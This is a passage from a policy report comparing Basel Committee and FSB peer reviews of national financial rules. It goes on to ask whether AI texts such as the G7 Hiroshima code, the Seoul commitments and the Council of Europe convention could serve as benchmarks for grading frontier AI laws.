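| Q2 2029 | European Union, Switzerland, United States | 11½ |
| Q4 2029 | Argentina, Brazil, China, India | 12 |
| Q2 2030 | Mexico, South Africa, Türkiye | 12½ |

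The leverage ratio reports come sooner. Those on China, the EU, Indonesia and the United States are due in the second quarter of 2027, and the last ones, on Hong Kong, Mexico, Saudi Arabia and Singapore, are due a year later.

Members' delays explain part of the wait, because assessors can grade only rules that members have finalized. The Committee also had to finish assessing members against earlier standards. It suspended its assessments of stable funding and large exposures in March 2020 because of the pandemic and resumed them in late 2021, according to Risk & Compliance. It did not complete that round until December 2025.

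The work itself is also slow. 황 reports that assessors will have to compare about 2,500 provisions in Korea's rules on risk-weighted assets. After receiving its leverage grade, the Korean regulator said it would use the experience to prepare for this larger review. 박 (2026) notes in *한국 은행들 국제기준 완벽히 맞췄다"…단순기본자본비율 평가서 최고등급 획득* that the Committee graded Korea's capital rules only "largely compliant" in 2016.

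The long wait for a review weakens the incentive to correct a lenient rule. An official who writes one in 2026 may have moved to another job by 2029, and banks will have had years to build their business around it, which will make it harder to remove. The self-assessment and the draft report can still prompt corrections, but only once the review begins.

The Basel text may also change before assessors review how countries have implemented it. A&O Shearman points out that several jurisdictions have departed from the final standards in the same places, which suggests that parts of the standards need revising. The Basel Committee wants every member to implement them before it reopens them. But it has already agreed to review parts of an older standard, on stable funding, after its assessors found the same deviations in several countries' rules. If it relaxes those parts, some of these countries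 will no longer deviate from the standard, even though they have not changed their rules.

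## Bank failures and divergent risk figures under compliant rules

A country can have the top Basel grade and still have banks that understate their risks or run out of cash. In the Basel Committee's studies, large banks made very different estimates of the risk of lending to the same borrowers. In March 2023, Credit Suisse and Silicon Valley Bank failed, although Basel reviewers had graded Swiss and US liquidity rules compliant.

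### The same borrowers, different risk weights

In July 2013 the Basel Committee published its first study of how banks with internal models calculate credit risk on their ordinary lending. It started with confidential supervisory data. Average risk weights ranged from 11% to 62% across 67 banks, and the Committee attributed up to three quarters of the variation to differences in the banks' assets.

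To investigate the rest, the Committee gave 32 large banks from 13 jurisdictions a common list of borrowers: 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. Each bank estimated the probability of default for the borrowers it actually dealt with. Banks using the advanced approach also estimated how much of the loan they would lose after a default. In most cases, the Committee told banks to assume a standard unsecured loan, so any remaining differences should have come from the methods of banks and supervisors, not from the loans.

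The banks mostly agreed on which borrowers were riskier, but not on how risky each one was. They disagreed most about losses after a default. For many of the government borrowers, the middle half of the banks' loss estimates covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide.

Suppose two banks each lend $100 million to the same government and agree on the chance that it will default. The first expects to lose 45% of the loan in a default, and the second expects to lose 20%. The risk weight is proportional to this estimate, so if the first bank's weight is 45%, the second's is 20%. At the 8% minimum capital ratio, the first bank needs $3.6 million of capital and the second needs $1.6 million.

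The Committee then estimated how such differences would affect capital ratios. It assumed that every bank had a ratio of 10%, and replaced each bank's risk weights for governments, banks and companies with the group median. For example, a bank might have capital of 10 and risk-weighted assets of 100, of which 40 come from these borrowers. If its weights for them are 20% below the median, using the median raises the 40 to 50 (40 ÷ 0.8). Total risk-weighted assets then rise to 110, and the ratio falls to 9.1%.

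Of the 32 banks, 22 stayed within one percentage point of 10%. Two fell by more than a point, one of them to 7.8%, which is below the international minimum. The other eight must have risen by more than a point, one of them to 11.8%, so most of the outliers were unusually cautious.

These ratios are rough because the companies on the list made up less than 10% of the average bank's corporate lending, and the Committee assumed that each bank treated its other corporate borrowers the same way. It also assumed that the banks' remaining business, such as mortgages, was in line with the median. The median may also be wrong, since nobody knows the true risk of these loans. If all 32 banks had been too optimistic, the comparison would not have revealed it.

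### How matching rules led to different figures

Governments and large companies rarely default, so banks have little experience to base their estimates on. The Committee visited some of the outliers and found that they had applied data on mid-sized companies to large ones or adjusted their figures by expert judgement.

The Basel text also left banks and supervisors a lot of discretion. Banks had to estimate their losses in a downturn, but the definition of a downturn was deliberately flexible. Many banks added a safety margin for uncertainty, and its size varied widely. For some types of borrower, supervisors could let banks wait up to 180 days without payment, instead of 90, before treating a loan as in default. About half the jurisdictions had used this discretion, which does not count against them in an RCAP grade.

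Some of the differences did come from national rules. When calculating a loan's maturity, some jurisdictions used the date the whole credit facility expired. Others used the earlier date when the borrower had to repay the current drawing, which lowers risk-weighted assets. An RCAP team might have caught a difference like this.

The study uses data from June 2012, before the Committee had published any final grades. It is therefore good evidence of how much freedom the Basel text left, but it does not directly test rules that had passed a review.

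The Basel Committee's 2016 follow-up examined loans to households and small businesses. Banks in different countries have few of these borrowers in common, so the Committee compared each bank's estimates with actual outcomes. Across the 35 banks, actual defaults averaged between 87% and 97% of the estimates, depending on the type of loan, but they ranged from less than half the estimate at some banks to more than one and a half times the estimate at others.

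When the Committee adjusted the banks to the group's average behaviour, most capital ratios again stayed within one percentage point of 10%, while the most extreme moved by two to three points. This is weaker evidence of inconsistent methods than the 2013 result, because few banks supplied more than five years of data and many outliers had been through a crisis in their home market, where defaults would exceed even a sound long-term estimate.

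Banks have to estimate how much unused credit customers will draw, because borrowers in trouble often draw on it before they default. The more troubling finding was that several of the 37 banks that provided data assumed customers would draw nothing from large amounts of credit that the bank could cancel at any time. They therefore held no capital against it, although they had no data to support the assumption. The Basel Committee's *Second report on risk-weighted assets in the banking book* (2016) also criticised banks for using data on one class of borrower to support estimates for an unrelated one.

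In 2013 the Committee listed minimum values for banks' estimates as one possible remedy for divergent risk figures. The limits on models and the output floor in the final Basel III standards should narrow the differences, but the Committee has not yet checked whether they do.

### Credit Suisse

Switzerland received the top grade in Basel peer reviews for its capital rules in June 2013. It received the same grade for its Liquidity Coverage Ratio rules in October 2017, according to an announcement reposted by riskcompliance.biz. In March 2023, Credit Suisse was close to insolvency, and the Swiss authorities arranged a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS. According to the Expert Group on Banking Stability, a Swiss panel, Credit Suisse was the first globally important bank to face imminent resolution, the official procedure for dealing with a failing bank.

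*Lessons Learned from the CS Crisis*, published by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA in December 2023, confirms that Credit Suisse met its capital and liquidity requirements and had comfortable reserves of liquid assets in the summer of 2022. But the bank had been through years of scandals and half-finished changes of strategy, and had paid high bonuses even after large losses. Clients lost confidence and withdrew their money very quickly, partly through digital banking.

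FINMA blames the bank's management for most of this, and comparing legal texts could not have detected it. But if a bank can comfortably meet the Basel liquidity requirement and be close to insolvency within months, the requirement may be too low for a modern bank run. RCAP assessors cannot reflect this in a grade because they take the Basel text as given.

#### Weak rules and relief for the parent bank

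FINMA also criticized the Swiss capital rules. Since 2013 the law had required FINMA to grant capital relief to individual companies within a banking group. This weakened the parent bank, which had the poorest capital position in the Credit Suisse group. A new treatment of the parent's holdings in its subsidiaries took effect in 2017, and FINMA found that it worsened the problem as the crisis deepened.

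The treatment of subsidiaries can change a bank's reported capital ratio, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. A parent bank has $54 million of capital, including $20 million invested in a subsidiary, and $400 million of other risk-weighted assets. If the rule deducts the investment from capital, the ratio is 8.5% ($34 million divided by $400 million). If the rule instead gives the investment a risk weight of 250%, risk-weighted assets rise by $50 million and the ratio is 12% ($54 million divided by $450 million).

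| Rule | Ratio at first | Ratio after the subsidiary loses half its value |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct the holding | 34 ÷ 400 = 8.5% | 34 ÷ 400 = 8.5% |
| Give it a risk weight of 250% | 54 ÷ 450 = 12.0% | 44 ÷ 425 = 10.4% |

Under the second rule, the parent looks much stronger in good times, but its ratio falls just when it needs to reassure its creditors.

The relief was partly a fault in the rules and partly a concession to particular banks. The legislator created the obligation, but FINMA had to apply it. RCAP assessors can review a law that provides for relief, but they would not normally grade a supervisor's decision about one bank. The Basel Committee also lists no full review of Swiss capital rules after June 2013, so the top grade predates the 2017 change by four years.

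#### What the supervisor knew

FINMA had plenty of warning about problems at Credit Suisse. Between 2018 and 2022 it carried out 108 on-site reviews at the bank and listed 382 points that needed action, 113 of them high-risk or critical. It also demanded extra capital and restricted some of the bank's business.

FINMA, judging its own work, cites these figures to show how little a supervisor can do with limited powers. It cannot fine banks or routinely publish its enforcement cases, and the law restricts its influence over how a bank is run. These are real handicaps, but the same figures show that FINMA had known about serious problems for years without getting the bank to fix them.

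FINMA admitted some shortcomings. In 2022 it had approved Credit Suisse's recovery plan, which set out how the bank would restore itself in a crisis, but parts of the plan proved unworkable. FINMA now intends to examine more closely whether such measures can be carried out. In April 2023, a month after the rescue, it also published a study of the pre-rescue period in which Credit Suisse earned full marks for its resolution planning, as Al Arabiya's *Credit Suisse crisis shows lessons to learn, Swiss watchdog says* (2023) reported. So even a dedicated review can make a bank look better prepared than it is.

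In December 2024, a less forgiving parliamentary inquiry held Credit Suisse's management responsible but found that the authorities should have been more alert to the danger (Wenger, 2025, *What has Switzerland learned from the Credit Suisse debacle*). This finding makes it hard to blame the supervisory failure on a lack of legal powers alone.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank was a Californian lender to technology companies. Unlike Credit Suisse, it was exempt from the liquidity rule that the Basel Committee had graded. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio compares the assets a bank can quickly turn into cash with the money it could lose in a month of stress:

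liquidity coverage ratio = liquid assets ÷ net cash outflows over 30 days of stress

The ratio must be at least 100%. In July 2017 the Basel Committee graded the US version of the rule compliant. At the time, the full rule applied to banks with at least $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures, the thresholds US regulators had used in 2014 to define their core banks.

In 2018 Congress passed a law easing the requirements for mid-sized banks, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve sorted large banks into four categories. Silicon Valley Bank later entered the category with the least strict rules. Banks in this category were exempt from the Liquidity Coverage Ratio unless they had at least $50 billion of short-term wholesale funding, which is broadly short-term money from sources other than ordinary retail customers. The bank passed that mark in December 2022 and would have had until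 the last quarter of 2023 to comply with a reduced version of the rule, but it failed in March 2023.

The Federal Reserve later found that the bank would have faced the full liquidity rule without these changes, because its foreign exposures had exceeded $10 billion since the second quarter of 2020.

| Requirement | Rules in force in March 2023 | Without the 2018–19 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity Coverage Ratio | None yet | Full rule; the bank would have missed it |
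| Stable funding over one year | None yet | Full rule; the bank would have met it |
| Paper losses on securities available for sale | Left out of capital; common equity ratio 12.1% | Deducted from capital; common equity ratio 10.4% |
| Bank's own liquidity stress tests | Quarterly | Monthly |
| Supervisor's stress test | First due in 2024 | Yearly from 2020 |

The bank's full liquidity ratio would have been about 91% in December 2022, $8 billion short of the requirement, and about 83% in February 2023, $14 billion short. It would have missed the full requirement at the end of every month from March 2022 onwards but met the reduced version throughout.

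The full rule probably would not have saved the bank. If the $14 billion shortfall was 17% of the requirement, the formula assumed outflows of roughly $80 billion over 30 days. On 9 March depositors withdrew more than $40 billion, and managers expected to lose another $100 billion the next day. A bank that exactly met the rule would have had about $80 billion of liquid assets to cover $140 billion of actual and expected withdrawals.

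But this calculation assumes the bank would have behaved the same way under the full rule. It would have had to publish its ratio every quarter, and the prospect of reporting 91% might have forced it to act sooner. Or it might have kept its foreign exposures below $10 billion to avoid the rule. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its review says that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure but would probably have made the bank more resilient.

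The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure a "textbook case of mismanagement" and also criticised its own supervisors, who had rated the bank's liquidity strong from 2017 to 2021. In three successive yearly examinations, they noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest rate risk, but they issued no formal finding until November 2022. The bank collapsed before they had finished downgrading its rating for that risk. The Federal Reserve partly blamed this slowness on a policy change after 2018 that required supervisors to gather more evidence before acting.

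### Why the US grade did not change

The exemption did not affect the US liquidity grade, which was given two years earlier. The Basel Committee lists no review of the US Liquidity Coverage Ratio rules since July 2017. Four months after the bank failed, the Basel Committee (2023) graded US rules on stable funding and large exposures largely compliant, but those are separate standards. The bank would have met the full stable funding rule anyway.

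A new liquidity review might not have counted the exemption either. If a country narrows its definition of an internationally active bank, the banks it excludes also drop out of the assessment, unless the assessors challenge the definition.

They would have had some grounds to do so here. Under the definition that assessors accepted in 2014, Silicon Valley Bank would have counted as a core bank from 2020. But it had $211 billion of assets by the end of 2021, so $10 billion abroad would have been only about a twentieth of them. A team could reasonably have decided that it was a domestic bank.

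### Is it fair to blame the RCAP?

In its defence, the Basel Committee can point to its Handbook, which states that judging the effectiveness of supervision "is not the purpose of the RCAP". This makes clear that a grade does not judge the condition of a country's banks. The IMF and the World Bank review supervision separately.

This answers most of the criticism over Credit Suisse. A team that compares regulations cannot be expected to predict scandals or to notice that a supervisor's warnings are having no effect. Adding supervision to the grade would require access to confidential files on individual banks, and a single grade would then combine two very different things, regulation and supervision. Keeping the reviews separate is sensible, though it does not guarantee that anyone will spot a failing bank in time.

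The defence is weaker for the differences in risk weights, because the Committee made outcomes part of the RCAP from the start. To its credit, it discovered the problem itself and published the results. But its studies of risk weights have no fixed timetable, unlike its reviews of national rules. Banks' calculations can therefore go unexamined for years, even though the capital ratio that investors rely on depends on them as much as on the rules.

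The distinction between rules and supervision is a weak defence of the peer reviews for Silicon Valley Bank, whose exemption was written into a published regulation that assessors could have found without inspecting any bank. The Committee can still reply, on a fair reading of its mandate, that its standards were never meant for domestic lenders. But the US authorities changed which banks the rules covered after receiving the top grade, and the grade stayed the same. The Committee could require members to report such changes, and could publish them next to the grade, without taking on supervision.

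## Financial Stability Board reviews, which compare without grading

Members of the Financial Stability Board (FSB) also review one another, but they do not give grades. An FSB report describes how far countries have carried out an agreed reform, points out gaps and recommends changes. Without grades, the FSB can review reforms worded too loosely for a Basel-style assessment, but outsiders find it harder to tell which countries are behind and by how much.

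The G20 governments set up the FSB in April 2009 in response to the financial crisis. Neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee can bind its members. Unlike the Committee, the FSB includes finance ministries as well as central banks and regulators. This can help when a reform needs new legislation, because finance ministries often draft it.

### Country reviews and thematic reviews

Peer reviews are an obligation of FSB membership, according to the FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* page. The *Handbook for FSB Peer Reviews* (FSB, 2017) describes two types. A country review covers one or two topics in a single jurisdiction, often to check whether the jurisdiction has followed earlier advice from the IMF and the World Bank. A thematic review covers one reform across all members.

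| | Country review | Thematic review |
|---|---|---|
| Planned number | About three a year | One or two a year |
| Team, including its leader | 3–5 people | 7–8 people |
| Duration | 6–9 months | 9–12 months |
| Work for each team member | 5–6 weeks | 6–8 weeks |
| Main report | About 15 pages | Up to about 25 pages |

At three country reviews a year, the FSB takes about eight years to review all its members. Thematic reviews are closer to the RCAP because they compare countries' progress on the same reform, but they go into much less detail. A 25-page report on some two dozen jurisdictions has about a page for each.

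The FSB leaves a thematic review to another body if the subject falls entirely within that body's field and the body has a comparable review process. This is why the Basel Committee checks national capital rules. The FSB concentrates on its own recommendations and on reforms that affect several parts of the financial system.

### From questionnaire to published report

A thematic review relies mainly on a questionnaire. The FSB's Secretariat drafts it with the review team. The Standing Committee on Standards Implementation, which manages the reviews, then approves it. Jurisdictions have two months to answer. The team can also ask for laws, regulations and data. The FSB invites comments from the public and sometimes questions firms.

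FSB teams depend more on a country's own account of its rules than Basel assessors do. Suppose a questionnaire asks whether the regulator can stop investors from withdrawing money from a fund in a crisis. A country might truthfully answer yes, even though its law requires a court order that takes three weeks to obtain. A team relying on that answer might miss the delay, which a Basel assessor would notice when reading the law.

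The Secretariat leads the drafting, and the team's experts contribute text. The reviewed jurisdictions can correct factual errors and add short responses where they disagree. The Standing Committee then discusses the draft, and the FSB considers this discussion a key part of the process. In a country review, the jurisdiction speaks first and explains how it intends to respond to the recommendations. The Secretariat revises the report to reflect the committee's consensus and sends it to the Plenary, the FSB's decision-making body, for approval.

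Under the FSB's consensus rule, a single jurisdiction cannot block a report that a clear majority supports, though it can have its own view included. The Basel Committee excludes assessed jurisdictions from the decision, but the FSB could not do this in a thematic review because every member is under review. The FSB's rule prevents one country from suppressing a criticism, but it does not prevent most members from softening the wording if they share the same weakness.

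The FSB's latest thematic review, published in October 2026, suggests that members will sometimes criticise themselves anyway. It covers the temporary public funding that authorities can offer while they deal with a failing bank. Reuters' *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding* reports that the review found fewer than half of jurisdictions had arrangements that were clearly defined, large enough and quick to use.

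The Financial Stability Board publishes each review immediately after the Plenary approves it. A jurisdiction can ask for the removal of information that could move markets, such as details of weaknesses in its banking system, but not information that is merely politically awkward.

One to two years later, the Standing Committee receives an update on the recommendations. If a country is lagging, the committee can propose a letter from the FSB's Chair, a discussion in the Plenary or a public statement of concern on the FSB's website. The first two put pressure on officials privately, whereas a Basel grade is public from the start.

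### Evaluation without a grade

The FSB does not grade countries as the Basel Committee does. The difference is easy to miss because both organisations call their work peer review and both monitor the G20's reforms. The FSB also announced the review of emergency funding under a headline that suggests grading, "FSB report assesses jurisdictions on public sector backstops".

An FSB report contains an evaluation, but under the Handbook the review "will not conduct assessments or assign assessment grades". The FSB explains that other organisations already have well-developed ways of grading countries, citing the IMF and World Bank reports on compliance with international standards. It prefers to report progress and recommend improvements. The FSB's *Peer Reviews* page also says that a country review does not assess compliance with international standards.

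Thematic reports can include summary tables of their main findings that show, for example, which countries have a final rule in force, which have only a draft and which have neither. Such a table is closer to the Basel Committee's dashboard than to an RCAP grade. If one country required investment funds to keep 10% of their assets in cash and another required only 2%, the table would show that both had a rule in force, but not that the first rule was much stricter.

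Unlike RCAP grades, FSB reports are supposed to distinguish, where appropriate, between countries that lack the capacity or legal powers to comply and those that are unwilling. For example, an FSB team could have treated the American ban on credit ratings as a legal constraint and directed its recommendation at Congress.

It could also have questioned the standard itself. FSB reviews aim partly to find out whether international standards work, and the Standing Committee can report any weaknesses to the organisations that set those standards.

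### Money market funds and a choice of remedies

Money market funds invest in short-term debt and usually let investors withdraw at any time, so in a crisis investors do better by leaving early. For example, a fund might have 100 million shares that investors can cash in for $1 each, but assets that would fetch only $98 million in a hurried sale. If holders of half the shares withdraw first, they receive $50 million, which leaves $48 million for the other half, or 96 cents a share. Investors who understand this have a reason to withdraw at the first sign of trouble.

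In March 2020, at the start of the pandemic, a rush for cash put funds under so much strain that public authorities had to intervene. The FSB proposed several remedies in 2021, such as making departing investors bear the cost of the sales they cause, and let each authority choose what suited its market. It published a thematic review of members' reforms in 2024.

A common grade would have been difficult to justify. One country could follow the FSB's advice by charging investors who leave a fund, and another by making funds hold more cash. To grade both on the same scale, assessors would have to decide how much extra cash is equivalent to a given charge, which would depend on the country's funds and who invests in them. A review without grades can describe both choices without answering that question.

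The FSB can still conclude that countries have not done enough. The FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), which draws on earlier monitoring reports, lists withdrawals from money market funds among the main areas where reform is incomplete, and describes implementation as uneven across jurisdictions. But when countries may choose their own remedies, readers can easily mistake a weak remedy for a strong one.

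### Crypto-assets and young rules

The FSB's review of crypto-asset rules followed the agreement much sooner than most Basel assessments do. In 2023 the FSB published recommendations for regulating crypto-asset businesses and stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep a steady value. By February 2025 it had announced a thematic review of members' progress and lessons learned, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB thematic peer review on global regulatory framework for cryptoasset activities* (2025). The results came out later that year.

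The review covered 37 jurisdictions, according to *FSB annual report warns gaps in 'crypto' regulation*, an article in the trade publication CoinGeek. The FSB has 25 member jurisdictions if the EU counts as one, so at least 12 of the 37 must have been non-members. Including non-members is an advantage when reviewing crypto-asset regulation, because a trading platform can serve customers around the world from a country that belongs to neither the FSB nor the Basel Committee.

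The FSB welcomed the progress but found "significant gaps and inconsistencies", and many countries had yet to act. The FSB's *Implementation Monitoring* page warns that uneven rules make a global market harder to oversee and let businesses seek out lenient jurisdictions. CoinGeek notes that the EU's crypto law came fully into force in 2025, while the United Kingdom and the United States were still working on theirs.

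Some of these differences come from slow legislation, but the recommendations are also open to interpretation. For example, they call for crypto-asset businesses to give customers comprehensive and transparent information about their finances. One regulator might think this means audited accounts every quarter, while another is satisfied with an unaudited statement once a year. An RCAP team would look for the minimum in the agreed text. If the text did not set one, the team would have to invent it and mark countries down for missing a requirement they had never accepted.

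Because the FSB did not grade countries, it could examine unfinished rules and report different interpretations while countries were still writing their laws. But the review came only two years after the recommendations, too soon to show whether the crypto rules work, so it cannot replace a later, stricter review.

### The Quarles review

In 2025 the FSB began to examine whether 15 years of monitoring had done enough to make countries carry out the G20's reforms. It appointed Randal Quarles, a former senior official at the US Federal Reserve, to lead the work at the request of South Africa, which held the G20 presidency (FSB, 2025).

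The FSB presented his appointment as a sign of its accountability because he came from outside, but he had chaired the FSB from December 2018 to December 2021, within the period under review. The four members who assisted him included Ryozo Himino, the chair of the Standing Committee that runs the peer reviews, and Mark Branson, who had led the Basel team that assessed the United States in 2014. They knew the system well, but some of them were judging work they had been responsible for.

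Their interim report, published on 13 October 2025, nevertheless found that members had not achieved full, timely and consistent implementation "despite the active programme of implementation monitoring". Reforms of derivatives markets were largely complete, and banks were ahead of insurers and asset managers on pay rules. But some countries still lacked the funding arrangements or legal powers to close a large failing bank safely. Quarles called the delayed or stalled reforms of recent years a concerning trend.

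Countries had generally done the most to implement the recommendations agreed soon after the 2008 crisis. The FSB suggests that the crisis gave them a stronger motive and that the pandemic later diverted their attention. A simpler explanation is that they have had longer to act on the older recommendations, though that cannot explain everything, since some reforms were well behind schedule even a decade after the FSB or another body finalised them.

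The interim report does not show that peer reviews are useless. The group did no new monitoring and had no unreviewed countries for comparison, so it could not tell how much less members would have done without reviews. The lack of grades also cannot be the whole problem, because countries have been late with the final Basel III standards too, even though they know the Basel Committee will grade them.

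When it discussed those standards, the group weighted countries by the size of their banking systems instead of only counting them, which the RCAP's grades do not do. If eight out of ten countries have adopted a rule but the other two have half of all bank assets, adoption is 80% by count, but the rule covers only 50% of the market. The group also named countries that were behind, such as Argentina and Australia, which had taken no steps on the new market risk rules. The FSB can therefore criticise individual countries in public without grading them.

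### The 2026 diagnosis

The FSB had promised a final report in 2026 on its monitoring tools and how to improve them. In its annual report that March, the FSB (2026) said it would next look for the root causes of the slowdown and make stronger monitoring a key priority. The report published in October instead covers how the FSB's way of making policy affects whether countries carry it out, according to the FSB's *Reports to the G20* page, which describes it as the review's second report.

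Portfolio's *Figyelmeztetést adtak ki a mesterséges intelligenciáról* (2026), a Hungarian news article based on Reuters, reports that Quarles's group found the main causes in differences between countries' legal systems, markets and capacity to make policy. The group also blamed the FSB for not always taking enough account of these differences, which made some recommendations needlessly difficult or controversial to apply.

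The Basel record supports this diagnosis in part. The Basel text did not accommodate the American ban on credit ratings, but better drafting would probably not have stopped the EU's legislators from exempting derivatives. Differences in national circumstances can prevent a country from following a standard, and they can also give an unwilling government a respectable excuse.

The group recommended that the FSB normally start with high-level principles for emerging risks and add detailed requirements only as it understands them better. This is sensible when nobody yet knows which detailed rule would work, but the crypto review is a reason not to expect too much from it. The 2023 recommendations were already high-level, and two years later many countries had not acted on them.

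The FSB's advice on artificial intelligence shows how hard it would be to grade countries against principles of this kind. The FSB has published 12 non-binding sound practices for financial institutions that use AI. Portfolio reports that one change in the final version calls for firms to set clear, risk-based thresholds for when an AI agent must ask a human for approval. Suppose two regulators turned this into law, one requiring approval for any payment above €10,000 and the other for any above €1 million. Both thresholds are clear, and both regulators could argue that theirs reflects the risk. An assessor could describe the difference but would need a more specific standard to call either law deficient.

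If governments also agreed on principles for frontier AI before detailed standards, they could start with reviews like the FSB's. They could add RCAP-style grades only once the standards were detailed enough for reviewers to identify where a national rule falls short.

### What a grade adds

The main differences between the two methods are as follows.

| | RCAP | FSB thematic review |
|---|---|---|
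| Main evidence | The text of the rules and data from banks | Answers to a questionnaire |
| Reasons for falling short | Recorded, but they do not raise the grade | Part of the evaluation |
| Faults in the standard | Not considered in the grade | Part of the review |
| Who approves the report | All members except the one assessed | All members, including those under review |
| Published result | Grades and a list of deviations | Findings and recommendations |

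A country may be more candid if it does not expect a grade. An official who admits in a questionnaire that a law is too weak risks a critical paragraph in the review, but not a grade that newspapers can put in a headline. How much difference this makes is unclear, because countries also give the RCAP damaging information, as the EU did in 2014.

Without grades, FSB reviews are harder to compare. The EU's two grades for counterparty credit risk showed that its law had become worse on that point, but a reader of two FSB reports would have to work this out from the text. The finding on emergency funding for banks has a similar limitation, because it groups a country whose arrangement is clear and quick but slightly too small with a country that has no arrangement at all.

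Grades also give countries a reason to act by a particular date, as the EU's corrections and the American proposal shortly before the 2014 grades suggest. An FSB member might also hurry to avoid criticism in a report, but it has no grade to improve. The FSB probably gets fewer quick corrections as a result, though the ones it misses are mostly to technical rules.

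## What national frontier AI rules could be compared with, and who would do it

As of late 2026, nobody can grade national frontier AI laws the way the Basel Committee grades banking rules, because governments have not agreed on a text precise enough to compare them with. A programme like the RCAP also needs a body that maintains the text and members who let others review their laws. Several organisations could become that body, but no group of governments has agreed to have its frontier AI laws graded.

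The texts that come closest to a standard for comparing national frontier AI rules are a G7 code of conduct, a set of company commitments made at a summit in Seoul, a Council of Europe treaty and a management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO).

| Text | Who agreed it | Who has to act | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct (2023) | G7 governments | Developers of advanced AI | None |
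| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments (2024) | 20 companies and other organisations | The same organisations | None |
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | 21 signatories, of which one has ratified | States and the EU | Binding on its parties once in force |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | National standards bodies | Any organisation that develops or uses AI | None, unless a law or contract requires it |

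### The G7 code

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, announced a voluntary code for AI developers on 30 October 2023, according to the National Law Review's *G7 Leaders Agree Guiding Principles*. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which the G7 started that May under Japan's presidency. The G7's digital ministers endorsed the full package in December, as Habuka and Socol de la Osa record in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*.

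The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* lists 11 actions. Under the code, developers should test their systems at several stages, particularly before release, for risks such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. They should also protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) from theft and share information about incidents.

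The Basel text works as a reference text because the Committee's members have promised to turn it into domestic rules by an agreed date. The G7 governments made no such promise about their code. They left each jurisdiction free to implement the actions in its own way, and they presented the code as something for developers to follow while governments work on more lasting rules. The code is written for companies, but that alone would not rule it out as a reference text, since much of the Basel text also consists of instructions to banks.

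Most of the actions are also too vague to grade. For example, under the code, developers should publish a report on every significant new release. The G7 suggests that it include details of safety evaluations, the model's important limitations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An assessor could look for each of these in a national law, but the G7 offers them only as examples and does not define a significant release. One country could require a report on every new model and another only on models trained with ten times as much computation as the last one, and both could claim to match the code.

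Under the most precise clause, labels on AI-generated content should identify the service or model that made the content but need not identify the user. An assessor could check a law against that in minutes. But even this clause applies only where labelling is appropriate and technically feasible, and it has little to do with the severe risks that frontier AI laws are meant to reduce.

### The Seoul commitments

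The Seoul commitments are closer in subject to frontier AI laws. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in May 2024, according to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's page of the same name (2024). The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Tech Monitor notes that the Chinese developer Zhipu also signed.

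Each signatory had to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework sets thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and explains how the company will stay below them. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted at least 12 companies with such frameworks, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. The commitments may therefore have had some effect, though companies were also preparing for new laws.

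Each company, however, chooses its own thresholds. Suppose two companies ask beginners to plan a dangerous experiment, and access to either company's model raises the share of workable plans from 20% to 50%. The first company sets its threshold at a rise of 20 percentage points, so it must add safeguards. The second sets its threshold at 40 points, so it can release its model as it is. Both have kept the commitment. If a country copied the commitment into law, the second company could legally release its model without adding safeguards, and an assessor would have to call the law compliant.

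Signatories also promise to review whether their safeguards are adequate and to take account of international standards, according to *New voluntary commitments*, an Effective Altruism Forum post that reproduces the text. These promises do not help much while the standards also leave the thresholds unspecified.

At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds, including for when a model's abilities could pose severe risks without safeguards, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. A shared threshold would be the nearest thing in AI to Basel's 8% minimum, but governments have apparently not agreed on one since.

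### The Council of Europe convention

Among the possible benchmarks, only the Council of Europe's convention on AI obliges states to act. This human rights organisation of 46 states, which is separate from the EU, opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. Parties must adopt measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

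The testing clause in Article 16 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) seems almost specific enough for an assessor to use. It obliges countries to require testing before an AI system's first use and after significant changes, but only "where appropriate". One country could therefore demand an independent test of every new frontier model, while another could decide that testing is appropriate only for systems that decide on welfare benefits. The text gives an assessor little basis for calling the second country's law deficient.

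The treaty applies in full to public authorities and companies acting for them, but it is weakest on other private companies, including the frontier developers that a review would most need to cover. Each party declares whether it will apply the treaty's obligations to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. The EU says it will apply the obligations through its AI Act. An assessor could check Norway's rules for companies against the treaty's text, but for Ukraine would first have to work out what it had promised.

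The convention also has large exemptions. It excludes national defence, does not require parties to cover national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet available for use. If someone stole a powerful model's weights before its release, the security failure might fall outside the convention.

The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) says that the convention does not expressly regulate the economic and market aspects of AI. An assessor would therefore have little basis for judging, as Basel assessors do, whether a weak rule distorts competition.

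The Council of Europe's AI treaty is not yet in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan, but only the EU had ratified it. South Korea and China had not signed. The treaty needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, according to BABL AI's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*. The EU is not a member, so the treaty still needs at least four more ratifications, including three from members. If these were all made by mid-December 2026, it would take effect on 1 April 2027. Each party then has two years to submit its first report, so the first reports might not appear until April 2029.

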